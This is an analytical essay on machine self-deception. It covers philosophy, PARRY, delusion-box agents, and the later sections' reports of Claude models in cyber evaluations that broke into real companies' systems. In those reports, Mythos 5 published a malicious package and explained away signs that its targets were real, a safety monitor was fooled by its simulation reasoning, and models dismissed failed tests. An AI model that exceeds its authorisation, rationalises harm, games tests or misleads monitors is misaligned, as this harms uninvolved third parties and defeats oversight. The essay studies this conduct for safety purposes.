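Small changes to Sylvia's story turn it into something other than self-deception. If she knows that she drove badly but tells her father that the examiner was prejudiced, she is lying to him. If nobody told her what she did wrong and she could not reasonably have known, she is ignorant. If she misreads one line of the result sheet, she has made an ordinary mistake, which a second look would correct and which could just as easily have been to her disadvantage.

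Wishful thinking is closer to self-deception, because a wish influences the belief. Mele mentions one way to separate the two, which is by the strength of the evidence against the belief. Sylvia would be thinking wishfully if she had only a vague memory of the drive, and deceiving herself if she had the examiner's list of mistakes.

Self-deception also overlaps with delusion. Bortolotti and Mameli note that self-deception always involves a motive, whereas some delusions, such as the belief that one is dead, don't seem to satisfy any wish. A self-deceiver may also abandon her belief once the evidence against it becomes strong enough, in which case it was never fixed enough to be a delusion.

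The same distinctions apply to a language model. If it treats a claim as false but prints it to please the user, it is closer to a liar than to Sylvia. If it has no information about the claim and makes something up, it is bluffing.

### What a machine would need

These accounts suggest four parts that a self-deceiving system might have. Davidson's version needs all of them, but Mele's can manage with less.

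| Part | Sylvia according to Davidson | Sylvia according to Mele |
|---|---|---|
| Something that makes a conclusion attractive | She wants to be a good driver | She wants to be a good driver |
| A means of noticing threatening evidence before accepting it | Part of her sees that it proves she drove badly | She finds it unpleasant, without working out what it proves |
| A way to divert or reinterpret it | The truth stays in a separate part of her mind | She skims it or gives it too little weight |
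| A cover story | She needs another explanation for failing, and for avoiding the subject | Helpful, but not always necessary |

In the simplest form of Mele's version, the middle two parts become a biased threshold, a rule that demands more from unwelcome evidence than from welcome evidence. Suppose Sylvia starts with odds of 16 to 1 that she drives well. She receives three independent pieces of evidence, each four times as probable if she drives badly. By Bayes' rule, the odds should fall to 16 to 64, which is a 20% chance that she drives well. If she instead discounts this unwelcome evidence, treating each piece as only twice as probable if she drives badly, the odds fall only to 16 to 8. Without a second belief or a secret plan, she remains 67% sure that she drives well.

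Engineers could build such a bias by accident. Suppose a coding agent has written a program that doesn't work, and checks it with an unreliable test that gives the right result 80% of the time. If the agent always accepts the first result, it will wrongly conclude that the program works 20% of the time. But if it accepts any pass at once and reruns the test after a failure, up to five runs in all, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is

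1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

In nearly half of these cases, the agent has seen at least two failures and only one pass, so its own log supports the opposite conclusion.

Whether this is self-deception depends on why the agent treats passes and failures differently. If a programmer merely chose a bad default, the agent has an unmotivated bias, which Mele calls cold. One way to find out is to reverse the agent's incentives. If developers rewarded it for finding faults, and it began rerunning the test after passes, its goal would seem to be influencing its reasoning. Kunda's experiment made a similar comparison between people the article threatened and people it didn't.

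All this weakens the claim that self-deception is hard to build. The claim is fairly convincing for Davidson's version, because one part of the system would have to understand what the evidence supports and keep that knowledge from the rest. Mele's version may need only one lopsided rule.

However, a lopsided rule gives limited protection. Three more pieces of evidence of the same strength would bring Sylvia's odds down to 16 to 64, which is where they should have been after the first three. A physicist who believes that the Earth is flat faces far more than six pieces of contrary evidence. Keeping that belief would require either a much stronger bias or something more like Davidson's machinery.

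Self-deception might also result from a missing part. Vilayanur Ramachandran has a theory about patients like the woman who said her paralysed arm was pointing at her doctor's nose. As Bortolotti and Mameli describe it, the left half of the brain produces explanations that preserve a person's existing picture of things. The right half compares them with what the person perceives and forces a revision if they don't match. In these patients, the part that detects mismatches no longer works properly, so the explanations aren't corrected. If the theory is right, a machine that was good at producing explanations would also need a part that detects mismatches to avoid this fault. Bortolotti and Mameli stress that a wish alone doesn't produce such delusions, so the damage matters too.

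### Colby's neurotic and paranoid programs

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tried to build programs with defences of this kind. In 1963 he described a program that simulated a neurotic patient. When two of its stored beliefs conflicted, it could replace the troubling one with a distorted version, much as psychoanalysts think people do. One such distortion, projection, turns "I hate him" into "he hates me".

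His better-known program, later called PARRY, simulated a paranoid patient. In *Artificial Paranoia*, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) gave it the life story of a 28-year-old post office clerk who bet on horses. The clerk had attacked a bookmaker after a quarrel and now feared that gangsters would kill him in revenge. An interviewer typed questions in ordinary English, and PARRY typed its replies.

PARRY searched every message for signs of ill will in a fixed order: first any suggestion that it was mentally ill, then references to its delusion, then sensitive subjects such as its family or looks, and then topics loosely connected with the delusion. Some of its interpretations were harsh; for example, its rules counted "How is your sex life?" as an insult.

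Three numbers, labelled fear, anger and mistrust, ran from 0 to 20. Physical threats raised fear, and attempts to humiliate or control the patient raised anger. Both followed the rule

new level = old level + rise × (20 − old level)

An insult that caused a 50% rise would take anger from 0 to 10, or from 10 to 15. Mistrust went up whenever fear or anger did. After each exchange, anger normally fell by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05. Ten polite questions could therefore remove 10 points of anger but only half a point of mistrust. Each rise in fear or anger also raised the minimum level of mistrust for the rest of the interview, so PARRY's mistrust could not return to its starting level.

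These numbers helped determine PARRY's replies, most of which came from stored lists. If anger was dominant, PARRY counterattacked, and if fear and mistrust were dominant, it became evasive. When it detected no ill will, it could answer normally.

Colby later explained paranoia as a way of avoiding humiliation. A man who suspects he is inadequate will feel ashamed if a remark seems to confirm it. If he can blame the speaker for wronging him, he doesn't have to accept the remark. On this theory, PARRY has something like all four parts. Blaming others is attractive because it avoids humiliation. PARRY's search for ill will picks out threatening remarks, its counterattacks and evasion deflect them, and the gangsters serve as a cover story.

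Colby and his colleagues tested the program PARRY by having eight psychiatrists each interview it and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without telling them that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the computer (*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, 1972). Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. Computer scientists did no better, with 32 right answers out of 67.

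Both groups did about as well as guessing. But with so few replies, the true success rate for psychiatrists could plausibly have been anywhere from about 36% to about 66%. The judges also had to work from finished transcripts. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if the judges could conduct the interviews themselves, because it understood language too poorly.

Simulating paranoia also happened to hide this weakness. PARRY recognised key words and ignored much of their context, as Colby and his colleagues thought paranoid people tend to do when they hear a threatening word. When it could not interpret a question, it could talk about gangsters instead, which would have seemed out of place in a simulation of a calm and attentive patient.

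Even a perfect result would have shown only that PARRY's conversation resembled a paranoid patient's. The programmers gave PARRY its false belief, so it did not acquire the belief by mishandling evidence. It did not use the belief outside the interview, and it had no other knowledge that could have corrected it. The four parts seem easy to write in a program that contains almost no information it would have to conceal from itself.

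A later version came closer to a model of a whole mind. Faught, Colby and Parkison (1974), in *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions in a Model of Paranoia*, treated paranoia as a set of modifications to normal processes. This fits the idea that irrationality needs extra parts, but Colby's team chose that design, so it doesn't rule out a simpler one.

### The delusion box

PARRY could misread a message, but it could not change what the interviewer had typed. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents that can rewrite their own inputs. The agents are variations on AIXI, and each has access to an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world:

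what the agent observes = *d*(what the world sends)

Here *d* is a small program that the agent chooses at every step. The box changes nothing at first, but the agent can make it show anything. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would use it.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Its reward signal | Yes, it sets the signal to the maximum |
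| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Yes, it shows itself the goal being reached |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, it shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Not consistently, because it learns little from images it made up |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let *p* be the probability it gives to having such a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. The maximum reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent will therefore use the box once

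*p* > 1/(2 − *r*)

If the agent could earn an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent values success half as much with each step of delay. If faking success took one step and achieving it honestly took four, the agent would choose to fake it if that had more than a one in eight chance of working. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, and not all of them are full proofs. Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument that AIXI would take control of its reward channel, according to Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) on LessWrong.

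An agent that uses the delusion box may not believe anything false, despite the box's name. It uses the box because it has correctly worked out what the box does. A driver who puts tape over a warning light knows that his engine may still be overheating. Likewise, the reinforcement-learning agent needs to alter only its reward signal and can leave its other observations intact.

This agent could remain very capable. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose program the world can rewrite. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive. It would keep its reward at the maximum and watch for anything that might interfere, which it could hardly do well if it had lost touch with reality.

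The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are worse off, because they generally have to replace their observations with invented ones. This leaves them blind to real dangers, but it doesn't make them deluded either, just as someone who closes his eyes doesn't believe that the room has gone dark. They also have a complete record of their actions, including every program they have given the box, so they have the information they need to discount its output.

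The problem is in the agents' goals. The designers wanted something to happen in the world, but they wrote a goal that depends only on a signal. As with the AI that put people on a dopamine drip, understanding what the designers meant would not give an agent a reason to do it.

A system that forgets could go from altering its inputs to fooling itself, as Ike did. A language model working on a long task might write "all tests passed" in its notes because that would let it finish, then reread the note after the real results had left its context window. It would then believe something false because of its own note, even if it had never planned to mislead itself.

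### Goals about the world instead of the signal

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2012) proposed a remedy for the delusion box. He begins with the example of his own dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are rather than what he can see. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he would know it was a film.

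A machine could do the same in two steps. It first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then judges how good things are by looking at the model:

utility of history *h* = the sum over *z* of *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

Here *q* is the agent's model, *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, and *u* measures how good that history would be. An agent that wants its owner's dogs to be well would calculate this expected utility over the states the dogs might be in. A reassuring picture would change the expected utility only if the agent took it as evidence about the dogs.

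Hibbard shows how this works in a toy world, which we can imagine as three lamps. The agent sees two of them and earns a point whenever it correctly says whether the hidden one is on. The hidden lamp always copies what the first visible lamp did one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can always be right. The first lamp follows a fixed rule, except that it does the opposite 1% of the time.

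The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it make the visible lamps appear however it likes. If it used the box, it would have to forecast the hidden lamp from memory, and the chance that no random change had upset its forecast would fall to about half after 69 steps. The agent's own model predicts that it would score fewer points this way, so it doesn't use the box.

This result depends on the random changes. Hibbard accepts that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would have a goal that gave it no reason to keep looking. He also gives examples rather than a general proof that such agents never blind themselves.

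The designer has to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, which is difficult in practice. Hibbard gives the example of a goal that assigns a value of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and something that corresponds to his health. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching, and if it picks the wrong person, it may work very hard to keep a stranger healthy.

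The agent's model must also be reasonably accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He wants something real and has not tampered with his senses, but his false belief still kills him.

An agent with a goal about the world may still pursue it in a way we wouldn't like. If the goal is to give people what they value, for example, the agent might change what they value. In a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that designers can prevent this by having the agent judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If people would object to the dopamine drip today, their objection could then count against it, even if they would be delighted with it afterwards.

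Hibbard's remedy removes a reason for corrupting the senses, but it does not by itself prevent the kind of self-deception that Mele describes. That depends on how the agent learns. Hibbard's agent chooses the model *q* with the highest value of

*P*(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*)

where the first term measures how well the model explains the agent's history and ρ(*q*) is the model's prior probability. Nothing in this formula depends on how good the world would be if the model were true. An agent whose learning also favoured models in which things were going well would be deceiving itself in Mele's sense, and it wouldn't need a delusion box to do it.

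## Whether self-deception would arise without being designed

Hardly anyone would deliberately build a machine that favoured models of the world in which things were going well, but a machine might acquire such a bias without anyone intending it. Evolution may have given people a similar bias, and one of the older arguments that machines would not deceive themselves starts from the reason evolution would have done so.

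### Four people who want to be chief

The biologist Robert Trivers thought that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) based an argument about machines on a similar idea. He imagines four equally competent people living twenty thousand years ago who each want to be a tribal chief.

| Candidate | Motive | What the candidate tells the tribe |
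|---|---|---|
| Blunt | The perks | "I want the perks" |
| Modest | The good of the tribe | "I would do as well as anyone else" |
| Sincere boaster | The good of the tribe | "I would do far better than the others" (believes it, but is wrong) |
| Liar | The perks | "I would do better than the others" (does not believe it) |

Nobody has a reason to support the blunt candidate, and the modest one has nothing special to promise. The liar might be caught, because his listeners have evolved to detect lies. The sincere boaster can promise a great deal without showing any sign of lying, so he wins the most support. Yudkowsky concludes that in a society of unbiased people, a mutation that made someone sincerely overrate himself would spread.

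Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose a boast wins ten supporters if the tribe believes it and loses twenty if the tribe catches the speaker lying. If listeners catch a third of all lies, the liar's average gain is

(2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 20) = 0

This is no better than keeping quiet, while the sincere boaster gains all ten supporters. But if listeners catch only one lie in ten, the liar gains seven on average, just three fewer than the sincere boaster. Three extra supporters might not make up for the harm from overconfidence, for example when the new chief leads a raid he can't win. So the explanation works best if people are good at spotting lies and overrating themselves does them little harm.

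Yudkowsky offers the story of the chiefs as an illustration, without measurements. People also reason in self-serving ways when they have nobody to persuade. For example, the women in Kunda's caffeine experiment were judging an article about their own health. A supporter of Trivers could answer that a habit evolved for persuasion might also operate in private. But on Mele's account, a wish only has to strengthen ordinary biases, which may not require an adaptation for deceiving others.

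### Why a machine was supposed to be different

Yudkowsky's argument about machines goes roughly as follows:

1. People compete for support by making claims about themselves, and their listeners try to catch liars.
2. A sincere mistake in one's own favour therefore persuades better than a lie.
3. Natural selection built mental machinery that produces such mistakes.
4. This machinery is a complex adaptation, with many parts that work together, and complex adaptations do not appear in source code by chance.
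5. A designed machine would not have been through this selection, so it would have no tendency to favour itself in its beliefs.

He accepts that a machine could have faulty beliefs, but sees no reason for the faults to favour the machine. In his view, it is as likely to start biasing its beliefs in favour of a randomly chosen tadpole as in favour of itself. He qualifies this by saying that a fault is more likely to involve something inside the machine than a tadpole. For example, a machine might come to value an internal indicator of success instead of the success itself. But he doesn't think such a fault would be more likely to take hold than one that favoured the tadpole.

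Yudkowsky also considers the reply that engineers might have to evolve an AI instead of designing it. He points out that they would not have to recreate life on the savannah. They could test each candidate program alone on a set of problems and keep the ones that scored best. A program that already wanted to solve the problems would gain nothing from also being selfish. To reproduce the human bias, he thinks, they would need three conditions:

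- social situations, where the programs can cooperate and compete;
- political situations, where they can lie or tell the truth;
- something like facial expressions, which others can see, which vary with what the speaker really believes, and which are hard to fake.

He says that these conditions could not come about by accident and that only someone extraordinarily reckless would create them deliberately.

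The fourth premise is the weakest for today's systems. It assumes that the bias needs complex machinery, but Mele's version of self-deception may need only one lopsided rule. Yudkowsky could still ask why such a rule would favour one kind of conclusion over another, since a random fault might favour any conclusion. In a trained system, the reward could be the reason. Training that rewards a coding agent for finishing tasks could easily favour the conclusion that the task is finished, even though it gives the agent no obvious reason to overrate its own character.

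### Copying the bias from text

A language model can also copy a bias that natural selection produced in people, without having to evolve it itself. Its training text contains a huge number of excuses, boasts and campaign speeches, and predicting them well requires learning how people argue towards conclusions they like.

However, a good predictor could write a convincing speech for any of the four candidates, including the modest one. At this stage, the model has learned to reproduce the bias of whoever seems to be writing. That bias might start to affect the model's own conclusions once something leads it to favor a side. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, cite Dash and colleagues (2025), who reported human-like motivated reasoning in models assigned a persona. But a model's reasoning under a persona is only weak evidence of what it would treat as true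 in other tasks.

### Answers that come before the reasons

Mirtaheri and Belkin studied a simpler case, in which a hint gives the model a reason to prefer one answer. They asked three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) multiple-choice questions about algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then again with a hint favouring each option in turn. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer that the experimenters attributed to the model, or a hidden label marking one option as correct.

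Suppose a model answers A without a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin call its response motivated if it switches to B when a hint favours B, and resistant if it stays with A. If the hint favours A and the model answers A, they call the response aligned, because the model would have given that answer anyway.

The models switched most often when the hint was presented as their own earlier answer. They switched least on the algebra questions and most on the common-sense ones. This fits the earlier tests of bias, where a chain of thought helped more with calculations than with judgements.

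The experimenters then looked only at cases in which the chain of thought did not mention the hint. They trained probes on the network's internal activity just before the model began writing its reasoning. Given one response that would turn out to be motivated and one that wouldn't, a probe could tell which was which 65 to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Probes that read the network's activity after the reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole chain of thought.

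Other probes were used to identify which option the hint had favoured. In one test on Qwen, they identified it almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning (99%) and near the end (95%), but did little better than chance in the middle. The model may have set the hint aside while it wrote its reasons and returned to it when it had to answer. But a probe can miss information that is still there, so the dip in the middle is hard to interpret.

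These results are good evidence of rationalisation, since the written reasons left out something that had changed the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model decided in advance. A model's answer is presumably easier to change when the model is uncertain, so a probe that detected uncertainty could predict a switch before the model had decided anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't yet know which features their probes use.

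The switches may also have been rational. If a model is evenly split between A and B, and an expert who is right 80% of the time says B, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of B. The model should switch to B, and its only fault would be failing to mention the expert. To find self-deception, we need a case where the model reached a false conclusion despite having good evidence against it.

### Three models that attacked real companies

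On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that might fit this description. They occurred during tests of how well its models could break into computer systems, in which the model had to find a secret hidden on a made-up company's machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' instructions described the tests as simulations with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI.

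Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs, it found the real company's website and broke in. It recognised each time that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. It then used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it decided that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged. When security scanners began installing the program, it assumed they were actors in the exercise.

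The third, an unreleased research model, lost contact with its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised that the company was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The models had received false information, and it was arguably reasonable for them to believe it. Tests of this kind often include realistic details, so a convincing website does not prove that anything is real. Anthropic noted that only the newest model had stopped, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

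Anthropic then changed its view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, suggested that motivated reasoning had contributed, but also blamed the way the tests were set up. On 9 September, a much longer Anthropic assessment concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing. It said the July account had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

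### Trusting the prompt, or explaining the evidence away

The simplest explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour is that it believed its instructions. Suppose the prompt made it 99% sure that everything it could reach was simulated, and that each new sign of reality was twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would have been enough to make the real internet more likely, and the run lasted more than 1,800 actions. But a perfect replica would produce the same signs as the real internet, so a model that thought it might be in one could have treated each sign as staged and stayed confident.

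The model should have been reluctant to believe that it was using a replica of the internet, though. The prompt said there was no internet access, but the model reached something that looked exactly like the internet. One obvious possibility was that the prompt was wrong. The alternative was that somebody had built working copies of email providers, payment pages and a software library for a single exercise.

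Anthropic tried to measure how far Mythos 5 had misread the evidence. It showed fresh copies of the model each result from the original run, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. The original model had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions (three in total). It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. For the research model, the comparison covered only the period when it was checking whether the internet was real. Fresh copies judged 66% of those results to be real, compared with 31% for the original.

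We should expect part of this gap even from an honest reasoner. The fresh copies had not seen the prompt saying that the scenario was a simulation, so they started with a different prior. Someone who knows she is on a film set will judge a pool of blood differently from someone who doesn't. The experimenters also asked the copies directly whether each result was real, but didn't ask the original while it was working on its task. The comparison therefore shows that context changed how the model interpreted the evidence, but not that the change was unreasonable.

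The change in the model's answers during the run is harder to explain by the prompt alone. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later, the figure was around 15%, and it was close to zero by the time the model published the software. A prior's influence should weaken as evidence comes in, but as evidence accumulated that the internet was real, the model became less likely to acknowledge that it might be.

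Late in the run, just after the system had compressed the older part of the model's history, the figure jumped back to about 40%. A likely explanation is that the model's earlier statements had been supporting the belief, and the compression removed some of that support. The model had written "simulation" so many times that its history looked like the work of something that knew it was in one.

Mythos 5 also reasoned strangely when questioned. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. It had said it would not take this step against a real target, so the questioner asked why it was going ahead. Mythos 5 replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. It had learned nothing new about the target, only that its estimate was inconvenient. Across many such exchanges in which it had admitted some chance of harm, it went back to claiming certainty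 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

Even a 5% chance that the company was real should have been enough to make the AI stop, because attacking a real company does serious harm and very little is lost by giving up an exercise. For the same reason, a pilot who is nearly sure he is in a simulator should still fly carefully.

### Did the belief make any difference?

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by replaying the episode from just before the model committed to its plan, with added signs that the systems were real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added signs, but the share in which it took the harmful step stayed at about 45%.

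The model gave the simulation as its reason for continuing, but would often have continued without that reason. The written belief therefore seems to have had little influence on the action at that point, so it looks more like rationalisation than a belief that guided the model.

When the experimenters added a line saying that the system was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never went ahead by the same route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model that stops only when it is certain of doing harm may have true beliefs about the risk but give it too little weight. Anthropic calls this recklessness and treats it as a separate fault from biased reasoning.

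The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the experimenters described its reply as a private note (27% of the time) than in ordinary replies (13%). A person who had fully deceived herself would presumably say the same thing in private as in public. The difference therefore suggests that some of the model's confidence was feigned, although Anthropic notes that the effect was not large.

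Anthropic also looked inside the network for signs that the model doubted its own story. One tool turns internal activity into descriptions in ordinary English. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 came with a description indicating that the environment was real. If those descriptions were accurate, this would resemble Davidson's divided mind. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive. Mele's version, in which the model never has to believe the truth, explains most of the other results with fewer assumptions.

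### Motive or momentum

Mele holds that self-deception also requires a motive. A language model might keep attacking a target without one, because a long record of attacks makes another attack a natural continuation. Anthropic found some evidence for this when it inserted a reminder to leave other systems alone. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

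This resembles the cold biases that Mele distinguishes from motivated ones. A person who has driven the same way to work for years may miss a roadworks sign without wanting the road to be open.

Changing the incentives can help to tell the two apart. Anthropic did something close to this with the research model by changing its instructions so that it could end the task without a penalty if the environment had failed. When copies of the model found that their target had gone, they all gave up within four turns. Of the copies started from the point where the original had been checking whether the internet was real, 40% gave up within ten turns. Pressure to complete the task therefore seems to have helped keep the model going. However, the test only measured whether the model gave up. A better test would also check whether being able to stop made the model read the evidence more fairly.

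When a questioner told the research model that it had accepted every sign of a simulation and explained away every sign of reality, it admitted at least part of this every time. But the question was leading, and language models tend to agree with people. Replays of the model's original investigation are more informative. In 75% of them, the model concluded that the internet was simulated, so the mistake was not a fluke.

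The model's decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic replayed the run from the moment when the model had recognised a real company, and it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of the replays. It never stopped when the real company's name was replaced with a made-up one, so the evidence did affect whether it stopped. But the contrast that had seemed encouraging in July, between two models that carried on and one that stopped, depended partly on chance.

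### How to classify the three cases

When asked during the attack whether the target company was real, Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time, so it was not deceived about that. Its mistake was about permission. It said that it was authorised to attack the company in 75% of its answers, but when asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. In replays of the run, it considered permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. Signs that the company was real did not reduce its attack rate, but a notice forbidding access reduced it from about 69% to 23%, counting browsing as an attack. This looks mostly like negligence. It would be self-deception only if the model had avoided the question of permission because it wanted to continue, as Mele thinks people sometimes do, and the results don't establish that.

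The research model is a better candidate. It looked for evidence, found a good deal that pointed to the truth, and interpreted it as support for the conclusion that let it carry on. Some of the evidence was confusing, since one well-known file was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. Still, the model held its false belief through hundreds of actions and acted on it.

Mythos 5 handled the evidence worst, but it is less clear that it had a settled belief at all. It gave different answers to different audiences, and its actions changed little when it began to write that the target might be real, so the simulation story may have been mainly an excuse.

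Misplaced trust in the prompt therefore explains how the false belief started in both of these models. It doesn't explain why Mythos 5 became more confident as evidence against the belief grew, or why it lowered its estimate when someone pointed out that the estimate was a reason to stop. Motivated reasoning explains both, but whether to call the result self-deception depends mostly on how much Mythos 5 believed what it wrote.

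Independent investigators may be able to say more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* explains that Anthropic has engaged METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and a wider set of transcripts. METR will also examine the fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model tried to abandon its task when it could no longer reach its target, but the command failed. It assumed nearly throughout that the systems it was attacking belonged to the exercise, though it never claimed to be in a simulation.

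### What training contributed

Nobody at Anthropic designed a model to explain evidence away, so these cases suggest that self-deception, or something very like it, can arise without being designed. The origin of the tendency is less clear. Howe and Carroll found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) that training a model with rewards that conflict with its stated principles can produce reasoning that justifies breaking those principles.

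To look for signs of this in its own training, Anthropic used a language model to flag episodes in which the model being trained recognised a rule, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the rule. The rate was about 2 to 4% for the five models it checked. If reward had been selecting for such reasoning, the rate should have risen during training. Instead, it fell for Mythos 5 from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late, and stayed about the same for several other models. This fits the view that the models had learned the habit before reinforcement learning began, perhaps from human text, though the early measurements may already include some effect of the rewards.

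Much of what Anthropic flagged was not self-deception. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whether it had broken the rule. That may well have been true, and if so, the model had no false belief about being caught. The closest match to self-deception was in about 10% of the episodes, where the model dismissed a failed test as an unrelated glitch. The coding agent that accepts a pass at once but reruns the test after a failure has nearly the same fault.

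A model could also come to believe it is in a simulation without having a motive to believe it. Many training tasks take place in mock websites and imitation software, so a model that guesses it is in a simulation during training will usually be right. Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to reach this conclusion whenever they are unsure. That assumption would be accurate during training but would become dangerous outside it. Using the guess to excuse something harmful would be a further, motivated step. Mythos 5 did this in about 0.025% of its training episodes, mostly in tasks where a fault had made the intended solution unavailable.

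A change in training can reduce the bias. Anthropic had created tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. Anthropic later compared the released model with a version trained on a wider set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the version trained on the wider set about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. The comparison supports the idea that pressure to finish contributes to the bias, since teaching the model that it could safely fail reduced it.

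### An audience for the reasoning

Yudkowsky's three conditions may also be closer to being met than he expected. A language model deals with people who reward it for convincing them, and it can tell them the truth or not. Its chain of thought plays a role similar to facial expressions, since developers read it, or have other models read it, because they hope it shows what the model is really trying to do.

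The advantage of believing one's own false claims has already appeared in one test. Anthropic ran one of its automatic monitors over the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's chain of thought, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation convinced it that nothing real was at risk. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half of them.

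That advantage would affect what a model learns only if the monitor's verdict influenced its training. Suppose developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning admitted to breaking a rule, but continued to reward it for completing the task. Training would then favour reasoning that argued convincingly that the rule did not apply, because it would avoid the penalty and still earn the reward. The model also uses its chain of thought to work out what to do, so an excuse that it wrote to satisfy the monitor could become a premise for everything it did next.

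Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought because it worries this would teach a model to hide its real reasoning. But in the spring of 2026, it discovered that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic has not linked this to the incidents, but the accident shows that developers can create one of Yudkowsky's conditions without meaning to.

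## What it costs to protect a false belief

To keep believing that the internet was simulated, Mythos 5 had to explain away repeated signs that it was real. According to an older argument, any lasting delusion has to be maintained this way, because facts are connected. Protecting one falsehood means adding others or avoiding certain questions, and both become harder for a mind that knows a lot.

### How one falsehood leads to others

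In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines telling a geologist that a pebble came from a particular beach. The geologist might see at once that this is false, because the rock is the wrong kind or too little worn. The liar doesn't know what geologists know, so he can't work out which other facts he would need to falsify. Yudkowsky also describes a man who says he was away on business. When a woman asks what the business was, he invents confidential talks with a client. She offers to ring his boss and thank him for including her friend in the talks, so the man has to claim that his boss is out of the office.

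Two days later, in *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky argued that lying about facts can lead to lying about the rules for judging facts. A creationist who discussed human anatomy in detail would have to misdescribe the retina, the brain and proteins. It is less work to misdescribe the theory of evolution and then defend that by misdescribing what scientists mean by "theory". A man who insists there is a dragon in his garage may end up claiming that beliefs about dragons don't require evidence. He could use this excuse against every objection, but if he applied it to other subjects, he could go wrong about anything.

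Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to machines in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has roughly these steps:

1. The world is too big and varied for a table of stored facts. A system that predicts well in new situations must rely on general mechanisms, such as noticing anomalies, forming hypotheses and testing them.
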